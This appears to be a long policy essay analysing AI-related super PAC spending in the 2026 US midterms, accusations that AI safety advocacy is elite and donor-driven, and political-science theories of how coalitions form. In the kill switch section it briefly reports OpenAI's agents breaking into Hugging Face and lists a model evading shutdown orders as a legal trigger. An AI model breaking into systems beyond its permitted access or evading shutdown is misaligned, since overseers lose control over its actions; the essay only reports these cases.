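Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, by the count Gage uses. The industry's side spent $27.9 million of that, and AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Outside groups of all kinds spent $3.69 billion on that year's congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the AI groups' share was only about 2% by either count.

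In the midterms, AI political groups spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two largest networks, the industry's Leading the Future and the safety-minded Public First, put $50.7 million into those races. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

The most expensive primary was for a Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Counts of the race's total range from $21.3 million to $27 million.) Bores, the safety network's biggest investment, lost to Micah Lasher, but voters did not clearly reject the network's policies, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Fortune (2026),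 Lasher told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had spent heavily on the race.

Elsewhere, the two networks' win rates in the primaries are nearly worthless as evidence, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two still to face voters, and that Public First had lost only the Bores race out of eleven. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that boasted a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

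The general election was a better test. The table covers the candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Group | What it did | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First (AI safety) | backed candidates | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (industry) | backed candidates | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Tomorrow Together (populist) | opposed candidates | none | 6 of 6 lost |
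| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | opposed candidates | 1 of 1 lost | 4 of 4 lost |

Public First deliberately backed candidates from both parties. It supported Republicans to gain allies for AI safety on the right, but most of them lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Leading the Future lost all three races it entered that Gage counts as competitive. Of these, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it put between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, into supporting a Republican whom her opponent nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

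The two populist groups together opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans, and all ten were defeated. The groups' combined total of targets was eleven because both had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

### Why a Democratic wave makes this weak evidence

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, without considering AI, gives the right result for 19 of the 21 different candidates in the table. The exceptions are Ricketts and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

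The populists' clean sweep looks much less remarkable against that background. If each of their nine Republican targets had had an even chance of losing, and the races had been independent, all nine would have lost about once in 500 tries. If the wave had already raised each target's chance of losing to 85%, all nine would have lost 23% of the time without any AI money. The true chance of a sweep would be higher still, because a wave moves many races together. The selection problem also applies here, since advocacy groups tend to pick opponents who already look vulnerable.

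The choice of targets was lopsided too. Four days before the election, Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Attacking mostly Republicans was bound to produce a good record in a Democratic wave year. Gomez's defeat is more interesting because the wave can't explain it, but it is a single race.

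A single result like Husted's defeat proves little. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million supporting him, and he still lost. It would be odd to credit the much smaller AI groups with beating him while concluding that $64 million on the other side made no difference. Some of Public First's results also don't test its November spending. White's figures show that its money for Ricketts and for Rhett Marques, a House candidate in Alabama who later lost, was spent on their primaries, which both men won.

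The two big networks opposed each other in one Florida race, where Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and the industry's network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, but voters were far more likely to be choosing between parties than between positions on AI regulation. Republicans can win on AI safety in some places. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won election to Utah's state senate after attacking AI super PACs.

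AI may also have helped to create the wave. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, because even more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. Any effect AI had came mostly through public anger and the parties' own campaigns, which reached many more races than the super PACs did.

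A fairer test would be whether the Republicans these groups attacked lost more support than similar Republicans they left alone. If both lost the same amount, the attacks probably achieved nothing.

### McCoy's argument from power

Alex McCoy's claim that AI safety cannot match the industry without powerful allies depends on this second route. McCoy told Transformer that the people AI already affects will fight hardest, and that they will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy calls these issues symptoms. The underlying problem, in McCoy's view, is a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody, which also worries people concerned about extinction.

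The argument is that the industry has more money than the safety campaign, but other constituencies have a kind of power that can make up the difference, and an alliance would put that power behind rules on catastrophic risk.

The first step did not hold for election spending in 2026. The industry's super PACs spent less than the safety and populist groups. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. McCoy could fairly reply that much of this money also comes from the AI industry, through people at Anthropic and other laboratories, and that a movement that depends on a developer's staff can't count on their money forever. Leading the Future also ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Election spending is only part of the industry's influence, since its companies lobby legislators and agencies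 directly.

The second step did better. Voters and employees could put pressure on the industry in ways that a larger advertising budget could not. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, and observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. A donation helps a candidate less when accepting it is embarrassing. By Curi's account, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman also withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the network, partly because of a revolt inside the company.

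But they did most of this without joining an alliance with AI safety groups. People who voted against a data center in Ohio did not need Public First's urging. If their anger weakens the industry anyway, a safety campaign benefits without compromising on its bill, and McCoy has to show that a formal alliance would add something. It might, because angry voters don't write amendments, and a legislator who wants to please them can offer lower electricity bills without regulating the laboratories. An alliance could persuade unions or parents' groups to ask for audits of frontier models as well. The midterms did not test whether they would, because nobody made their support conditional on AI safety law.

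A further difficulty is that a safety law in 2027 or 2028 will need votes from some of the remaining Republicans, and the populist groups showed, at most, that they could help to remove Republicans. Leading the Future told Axios that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. This advice suits the group, which wants light regulation, but it is right about the 60 votes. The Democrats' new majorities are also far too small to override a veto on their own.

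## Whether a wider coalition answers the charge of elitism

Opponents of AI safety laws often attack the people behind them, calling the campaign an elite project. Supporters of a broad coalition hope that including unions, churches and parents' groups would make this label hard to believe. Critics mean at least four things by it: that a few rich donors pay for the field, that its members are unlike the public, that it serves AI companies, and that it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Each charge involves different facts, and a different kind of partner could help answer it.

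### The donors

The complaint about money comes mostly from the right. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

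The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, gives a much larger figure of $5.9 billion over six years. Its research appears in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The total includes left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI.

The basic claim that funding is concentrated is correct, though. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes Moskovitz-funded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

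There may soon be more donors, but many of them will owe their wealth to AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

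The critics' side also has concentrated funding, though that doesn't make the safety field's funding any less concentrated. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from a few investors and executives. Sacks has also launched an AI super PAC.

### The members

Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to transhumanism, online "rationalist" communities and, later, effective altruism. They also cite Lazar and Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Transformer reported that the attendees at the March 2026 rally outside Anthropic were mostly men, nearly all of them white. The same article cites a survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women hold technical jobs in AI safety. Some insiders also see theField as too closed.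 In another survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about the community's mistakes, and insularity was one of their main complaints. These are only impressions and scattered surveys, but they all suggest that the community is narrow.

The right's version of this complaint is about partisanship. The Bull Moose Project says the movement hires a few Republican lobbyists as cover while its staff, donors and agenda remain Democratic.

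Adding new people to the coalition doesn't answer either version of the charge unless they help make decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship for about a dozen online creators, seven of them women, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs, and her audience is about 70% female and includes many people in the African diaspora. The fellowship could bring the subject to people who would never read a technical essay, but it doesn't give them a say in what safety groups ask Congress for.

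### Ties to AI companies

Critics on the left and the right suspect a business motive. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, relays the view that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their own stake in AI's adoption. Industry super PACs accuse safety groups of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

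The field does have financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Austin Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that people in the field have long argued over that grant. Some think it sped up a dangerous race, while others think OpenAI would have found the money anyway and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared the field's position to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

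But we can't infer a law's effects from a donor's shares. The FRONTIER Act places greater duties on larger developers, and a halt in development, which some safety groups want, could wipe out much of the value of an investment in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, makes a more plausible criticism. He told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the laboratories, but that many may be too "cozy" with them to propose anything that would hurt them much.

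A union or consumer group could help answer the charge of elitism by insisting on a rule that Anthropic dislikes. Recruiting fifty new partners to support a bill that Anthropic had drafted would not reduce the suspicion.

### People harmed now

Brian Chen objects mainly to the remedies that governments offer under the heading of "safety". Chen argues that technical audits and reporting requirements leave surveillance and the weakness of workers untouched, and borrows a parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration presented protection from racist mobs as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state look legitimate, so that reform came to mean modernising the police.

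Chen therefore tells people who care about present harms to resist the broad "safety" label. For such a critic, a wider coalition may make matters worse, because it lends AI safety the reputation of civil-rights groups while the bill still contains only audits. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, raised a different concern, telling the Inquirer that the money going to both the safety and industry camps has polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

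It is less clear that concern about extinction risk has crowded out attention to present harms. Campos and Schiff find that the AI ethics movement has been unusually successful for an emerging technology field, and that government documents on AI very commonly include large sections on ethics. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered housing, work and education as well as frontier models. But a section in a strategy document does not by itself protect anyone, so the obvious way for a coalition to answer this complaint is to win concrete gains for the people affected by present harms.

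### Partners with their own money

A union funded by its members' dues can leave an alliance and still pay its staff. A nonprofit that depends on the alliance's main donor risks its budget by disagreeing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it agrees or is being careful. The union's support is therefore much better evidence that people outside the donor's circle want the law.

Many groups fall in between. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving among its donors, along with the Omidyar Network and several individuals. The group takes no money from companies or foreign sources and says it operates independently of its donors. Open Philanthropy once recommended $3 million for it over two years. Disclosing its donors answers the charge of secrecy but not the charge of dependence on rich people, because relying on two billionaires'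 foundations is only slightly better than relying on one.

Humans First is a harder case. The group grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who was known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the January 6 rally in 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right work too differently for the original plan to succeed. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, thought the relaunch changed only how the group presented itself.

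Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived and had taken none of his money. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's May letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The signatories have their own reputations to lose, so it would be unreasonable to treat them as Moskovitz's employees. But safety campaigners could happily have written the same letter, so it doesn't show who directs the group.

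### Leicht's argument about organised support

Leicht thinks paying to build a popular movement would make existing public concern less useful. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly because millions of other voters may share their views. If a foundation recruited the activists, they are weaker evidence of what other voters think. Opponents can then point to the foundation to dismiss even the concerned people whom nobody recruited.

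Leicht's example is the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws. Senators believed that the conservative opposition around Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. Leicht argues that they would have had an easy one if safety donors had been organising the populist right beforehand. Senior Trump administration officials were already watching the field's funding and dismissing much of the advice they could link to its major donors.

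Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that voters feel strongly about a bill, and then 5,000 people call. If the chance of getting that many calls is 60% when voters feel strongly and 10% when they feel weakly, the senator's estimate rises to 86%. If the senator then learns of a paid phone campaign that would raise those chances to 80% and 50%, the estimate falls to 62%. This discount reduces the influence of people who called unprompted as well as those who followed a script.

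The usual reply is that every movement needs organisers to book venues and tell people when votes are happening, and that a voter who heard about a bill from a paid organiser can still vote against a senator who opposed it. Leicht has heard a version of this reply and thinks it is wrong about how politicians judge public support.

Paid reach is also easy to mistake for support. ControlAI, a British safety nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is "silly".

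Leicht's argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. After the midterms, a senator could learn about the public mood from exit polls and local votes on data centers. If the senator in the example already thinks there is an 80% chance that the public feels strongly, even the suspect calls raise it to 86%. This evidence is less useful for auditing frontier models, where campaigners still depend on polls and organised supporters.

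Leicht's alternative has also faced this charge. He recommends separate groups that speak for particular constituencies, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (April 2026) examined Encode's donors and lobbying. Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, had hired the same law firm in Nebraska within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the Republican Doug Fiefia days before he introduced a safety bill, then commissioned a favourable poll and used it in mass texts to voters. Most of this is ordinary lobbying, but the Secure AI Project doesn't publish its donors, which makes suspicion reasonable. Fiefia still won his next election.

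The people who make these accusations are organised too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) drew on more than 10,000 tweets and found that accounts with ties to the industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread the claim that AI safety is a bought campaign. Some of the accounts studied had no known industry ties. Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading the claim, so the analysis can't show what share of sceptics they represent. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* found that the legal president of Build American AI, part of the industry's campaign, was formerly a managing director at Targeted Victory, which Meta had allegedly hired to turn the public against TikTok.

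Campaigners should therefore expect the accusation whatever they do, but Leicht does not measure how much trust a group loses when people learn who pays for it. In a footnote, he accepts that PauseAI did not undermine the fight against the moratorium by joining it, because its part was tiny compared with Bannon's. Perhaps a little donor-funded organising does no harm when most of the visible support comes from elsewhere.

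### The kill switch bill

In July 2026, the bipartisan push for an AI kill switch was also accused of being manufactured. In October, Wang (2026) made a broader claim in *Investigation*, a Stanford Review article, alleging that effective altruists had made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

The bill's sponsors come from both parties, Ted Lieu being a California Democrat and Nathaniel Moran a Texas Republican, but the critics have a point about how narrow its support was. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists five supporting organisations, all of which campaign on AI: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. The list includes no union, church, parents' group or business association, and at least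 one of the five takes money from Coefficient Giving.

"Manufactured" is still the wrong word, because astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised by its funders as spontaneous public feeling, and these groups signed as policy organisations under their own names. They also gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that brakes would let American AI accelerate, while ControlAI's Connor Leahy called the bill a step towards dealing with extinction risk. The timing also has a simple explanation, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and Lieu's office gave that as a reason for the bill.

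Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so the result is stronger evidence that the bill is politically safe to support than that voters were demanding it.

Another complaint, that the government could shut systems down arbitrarily, is overstated. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website lists triggers such as a model evading shutdown orders, or conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Homeland Security secretary would still have to judge whether an event qualified.

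Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An endorsement from an electricians' union or an insurers' association would make the charge of elitism much harder to repeat.

### Checking an alliance for independence

An assessment of any alliance should start with who funds its members. If eight of ten partners get most of their money from one foundation, the alliance is closer to having three independent members than ten. A partner that could keep its staff without that foundation's money adds more independence than one that would close.

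It also matters who can veto a position. A group with a vote on joint statements might stop the alliance from endorsing a weak bill, but a group that only lets the alliance use its logo can't. Donors can have an unwritten veto, because staff avoid proposing what they expect a donor to reject. A public disagreement between a group and its main donor is useful evidence that the group can refuse what the donor wants.

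The hardest evidence to fake that partners share control of an alliance is a change of policy. Comparing the alliance's first proposal with its latest can show whether a partner added or removed a demand, preferably against the original campaigners' wishes. There is no mention of such a change in the five statements supporting the kill switch bill. If partners joined after the text was final and it didn't change, they may sincerely support it, but they haven't shown that they share control.

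If a partner wins a concession in a bill, its endorsement is weaker evidence about the rest of the bill but stronger evidence that the partner isn't a front.

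## How much agreement an alliance needs

Partners that have their own money and members may also have their own views about AI. A union that supports an audit law may think job losses are the main problem, while a parents' group worries about chatbots. Political scientists who study long policy disputes argue that lasting allies need to agree on what the problem is and who should deal with it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can cooperate if they agree on what to do, even for different reasons. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes alliances in which people use the same word for different things and often don't notice. An alliance for AI safety laws could work in any of these ways, and how long it lasts would depend on which way it works.

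### Beliefs about the problem

The advocacy coalition framework is a widely used theory of how groups compete over policy. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s for disputes that combine conflicting goals with hard technical questions, such as disputes over water and energy. They followed these disputes for a decade or more and counted officials, judges, journalists and researchers as participants, along with legislators and interest groups.

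Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sorted the participants' beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality or how far to trust markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole policy field. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should act. Secondary beliefs concern details such as a programme's budget or the wording of a rule.

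In AI policy, a general dislike of government would be a deep core belief. The view that companies are building systems they can't control, and that the government should stop them, would be a policy core belief. An opinion on how many weeks an auditor needs with a model would be a secondary belief.

An advocacy coalition is a set of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate what they do. Deep core beliefs are too general to identify allies on a particular subject. Sabatier notes that some conservatives who prefer markets accept substantial regulation of water pollution, because they think markets fail there. Secondary beliefs are too narrow and change too easily. People who agree on the problem and the remedy trust each other more and spend less time bargaining over each decision. They can also coordinate with little effort, by watching what their allies do and adjusting their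 own plans.

Wanting the same outcome is a weaker bond than agreeing on the cause of the problem. In California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed marine protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem. They formed two subgroups within one coalition, each with its own pattern of cooperation. Unions and AI safety groups could divide in the same way if both wanted to restrain AI laboratories but the unions blamed greedy employers and the safety groups blamed an unsolved technical problem.

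### Why opponents look worse than they are

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected people to see their opponents as more powerful, less trustworthy and more malicious than they are. They called this the devil shift, and it has two causes. People filter new information through what they already believe, so they discount evidence that an opponent is reasonable. They also feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember their defeats better than their victories. Fear of opponents who seem strong and malicious then brings allies closer and makes them less willing to talk to the other side.

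This matters for AI alliances because some possible partners are suspicious of each other. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms attacking each other while large technology companies and investors prepared to fight both kinds of regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry's talk of future dangers with cigarette makers' tactic of calling for more research. A reader who accepts that comparison will find it hard to sign a letter with anyone who talks about extinction. But suspicion is a devil shift only if it is exaggerated, and some safety groups do have financial ties to AI companies.

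Campaigners are unlikely to argue a partner out of its policy core beliefs before a vote. Sabatier thought that new information mostly changes secondary beliefs, and that even this can take ten years or more. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe the conditions in which they expect rival coalitions to learn most from each other. One is moderate conflict, because people ignore minor disputes and defend their positions in bitter ones. A respected forum with professional norms also helps, as does a question on which people accept the same data. One such question is whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. It is much harder to settle with data whether a future system would seize power.

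Weible and Nohrstedt report that learning within coalitions tends to reinforce what members already believe. Studies of learning between coalitions have had mixed results, and one found that learning extended even to policy core beliefs, which the framework had not predicted.

In Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, large policy changes usually follow a shock, such as an election, a recession or a disaster. A shock can give the weaker coalition new resources or make members of the dominant coalition reconsider. The 2007 version of the framework added two more causes of large change, which are shocks from within the policy field, such as an oil spill, and negotiated agreements between rivals. A serious AI accident might therefore do more than years of meetings to align a union with safety campaigners.

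### How stable coalitions have been

The framework's best-known prediction about alliances is that, in a major dispute over policy core beliefs, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for about a decade. Researchers have had many chances to check this. In *There and Back Again*, Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017) catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014 alone. The results are inconclusive, since Weible and Nohrstedt found both stable coalitions and defections in the studies they cite.

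A later review, *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), explains some of the variation. It screened 742 papers published up to June 2020 and analysed 45 documents on how coalitions coordinate. Several studies found that people with similar policy core beliefs were more likely to work together, but others found that shared beliefs were not enough. In a Swedish study, for example, most organisations opposed more fracking but formed only scattered clusters. In California, shared beliefs had no significant effect on who worked with whom in regional land-use and transport planning.

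People can also cooperate without sharing beliefs. Members of American marine aquaculture partnerships did so, though their policy field was fairly calm and they had a common interest in developing the industry. Legislators had created the partnerships, so the members had not simply chosen each other. Shared beliefs seem to matter more in heated disputes, but they were only moderately important even in the fierce arguments over fracking in New York, Colorado and Texas.

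Wesche and colleagues also write that members at the centre of a coalition are more loyal, while those at the edge may leave for another coalition if it offers them more influence. A group that runs short of money may put its own survival first. Trust helps, but researchers disagree about whether it comes before cooperation or grows out of it.

A safety campaign's new partners would mostly start as peripheral members. For a union, frontier AI is one subject among many, and a better offer on wages or layoffs could draw its attention away. The review found little research on how a varied membership affects coordination, which is what a broad AI coalition would most like to know. Of the empirical studies it covers, about half were set in the United States, the most common subject was water policy, and none was about AI.

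### AI as a new policy field

The prediction of ten-year stability is meant for policy fields with established sides. In a new field, people are still working out what they think, so they have trouble recognising their allies. Wesche and colleagues report that in such fields trust and earlier contacts matter more than shared beliefs, and that coalitions are often brief. Public Welfare Foundation (2025) calls such alliances "coalitions of convenience". They usually disband once they have stopped a policy or won what they wanted, though some become permanent.

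The few studies that apply the framework to AI mostly describe a field at this early stage. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) examines 130 responses to a White House request for comments on technologies such as facial recognition, and treats the subject as a new field without established coalitions. The comments date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the organisations involved in AI politics have since become much easier to tell apart. *What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026) uses the framework to compare what stakeholders told the European Commission in 2020 with the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

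*A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) proposes that new policy fields go through problem discovery, differentiation and consolidation before stable rival coalitions appear. Its case study is Britain's response to COVID-19. American AI politics in late 2026 looks closest to the differentiation stage. The factions have names, money and favourite candidates, but Bannon and Sanders can still appear at the same assembly.

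Some possible partners hold very different beliefs. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-style texts by people worried about existential risk, people who want to accelerate AI, and critical scholars who focus on present injustice. The three groups differ about the future they want, what is wrong with society now, the role of science and technology, and how much control people have over AI's risks. If Sabatier is right, the people worried about existential risk and the critical scholars should end up in separate coalitions. Manifestos probably overstate the differences, though, because people write them to stand out.

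But Sabatier also thought that coalitions have more reason to be inclusive and to compromise when a political system requires wide consent, as the American one does. A safety campaign that worked only with people who shared its policy core beliefs would struggle to find 60 senators, so it needs some allies who see the problem differently.

### One measure, several reasons

Sunstein's work explains how such allies could cooperate. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) asks how courts function when judges disagree about almost everything fundamental, including justice and liberty. Sunstein's answer is the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper theory. For example, people can support the same law protecting an endangered species because they think humans owe it something, because they value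 its place in an ecosystem, or because they hope it will yield a medicine.

People can also agree on a broad principle and disagree about what it requires. Legislators have created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means. Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particulars. Judges who can't agree on a general theory of punishment may still agree that the speed limit was 60 miles an hour and that the defendant broke it.

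A safety researcher might support an AI audit bill to catch dangerous abilities before release, while a conservative might support it because they think a few executives have too much power. The two don't have to agree on which danger is greater if the bill specifies which models it covers, what the auditor tests and who sees the results.

Advocacy groups differ from judges in two ways that limit the comparison. A group can leave an alliance at any time, whereas a judge has to decide the case and keep working with the same colleagues. A group also has to persuade its members to call senators about the bill, and members who care mostly about jobs may not call even if they agree that audits are sensible.

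### Stix and Maas on AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to the dispute between people who focus on AI's near-term harms and people who focus on its long-term dangers. They recommended such an agreement when a disagreement looked unlikely to end soon and a practical problem was urgent, and they thought both conditions held for AI.

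Their evidence is historical. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in 2003 over what the technology could do, and the authors think the field lost a chance to promote responsible development as a result. By contrast, a group of natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. The authors chose these cases to support their argument, and both cases involve experts, who share methods and professional standards that a church and an AI laboratory's former employees do not.

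Four areas where Stix and Maas suggest the two camps could work together are research with a potential for misuse, military AI, disinformation, and systems that manipulate people's choices. One person might object to companies using manipulative systems to exploit users today, and another might fear that a future government could use them to make its values permanent, but both could support limits on their use. Military AI was the strongest example, because activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked on it together for years.

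Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks to cooperating without exploring the underlying disagreement. Partners may not know which new question will end their cooperation. An early agreement on one policy may stop a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. A careless agreement may cover only a vague principle such as "responsible AI", leaving the partners with no policy and no further discussion of their differences. Stix and Maas therefore advise agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

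### One word, several meanings

*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) introduces the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on vague language. Such an alliance forms when people who value different things use the same word for them. When one member says that X is important, the others agree, but each has a different X in mind. The more meanings the word has, the more people can join.

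Critch's main example came from long, informal conversations with about thirty people between 2008 and 2018 about what they meant by "consciousness". Critch recalls 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and a sense of where one's limbs are. When Critch told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Critch admits the method was weak. Critch kept few notes, spoke mostly to academics, and steered people away from simple definitions such as "awareness" on which they might have agreed. The conversations may therefore overstate the confusion about consciousness, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

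Such an alliance has to leave its shared word undefined, because a definition would split the members into smaller groups. Members may avoid a definition on purpose, or they may just never get round to writing one. Critch expects alliances that resist clarification to last longer, so the confused words tend to stay in use.

Critch lists "safety" and "alignment" as possible examples but doesn't argue for either. "Safety" is plausible because the AI factions use the word differently. Suppose 62 senators say they support "AI safety", of whom 25 mean protecting children, 20 mean keeping control of powerful systems and 17 mean preventing discrimination. A resolution praising AI safety would pass easily, but a bill on loss of control alone might start with only 20 firm votes.

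In Sunstein's kind of agreement, people support the same text knowing that their reasons differ. People who agree in Critch's sense support the same word and may discover only later that they wanted different texts. A campaign can tell which kind it has by asking each partner separately to write down what a bill would have to contain. It may lose some partners by asking, but if it doesn't ask, an opponent can expose any disagreement by offering an amendment that forces everyone to choose a meaning.

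### How long the same alliance would last

Suppose five groups call for "AI safety audits" in January 2027. A committee publishes a bill that autumn, and Congress passes it in 2028.

If the groups share policy core beliefs, Sabatier would expect most of them to stay together after 2028, possibly for a decade. They would still agree that AI developers need outside supervision, so they would defend the auditors' budget and oppose attempts to weaken the rules.

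Allies who agree only on a measure have no particular reason to keep working together once it passes. They could also split earlier if an amendment removed the part one of them wanted. Their agreement would need to last only until the final vote, but someone else would then have to look after the law.

If the members agree only on the word "safety", their alliance is most at risk in the autumn of 2027, when the bill specifies what auditors will look for. Until then, it could be the most comfortable kind of alliance. It could also last for many years if it never tried to write a law.

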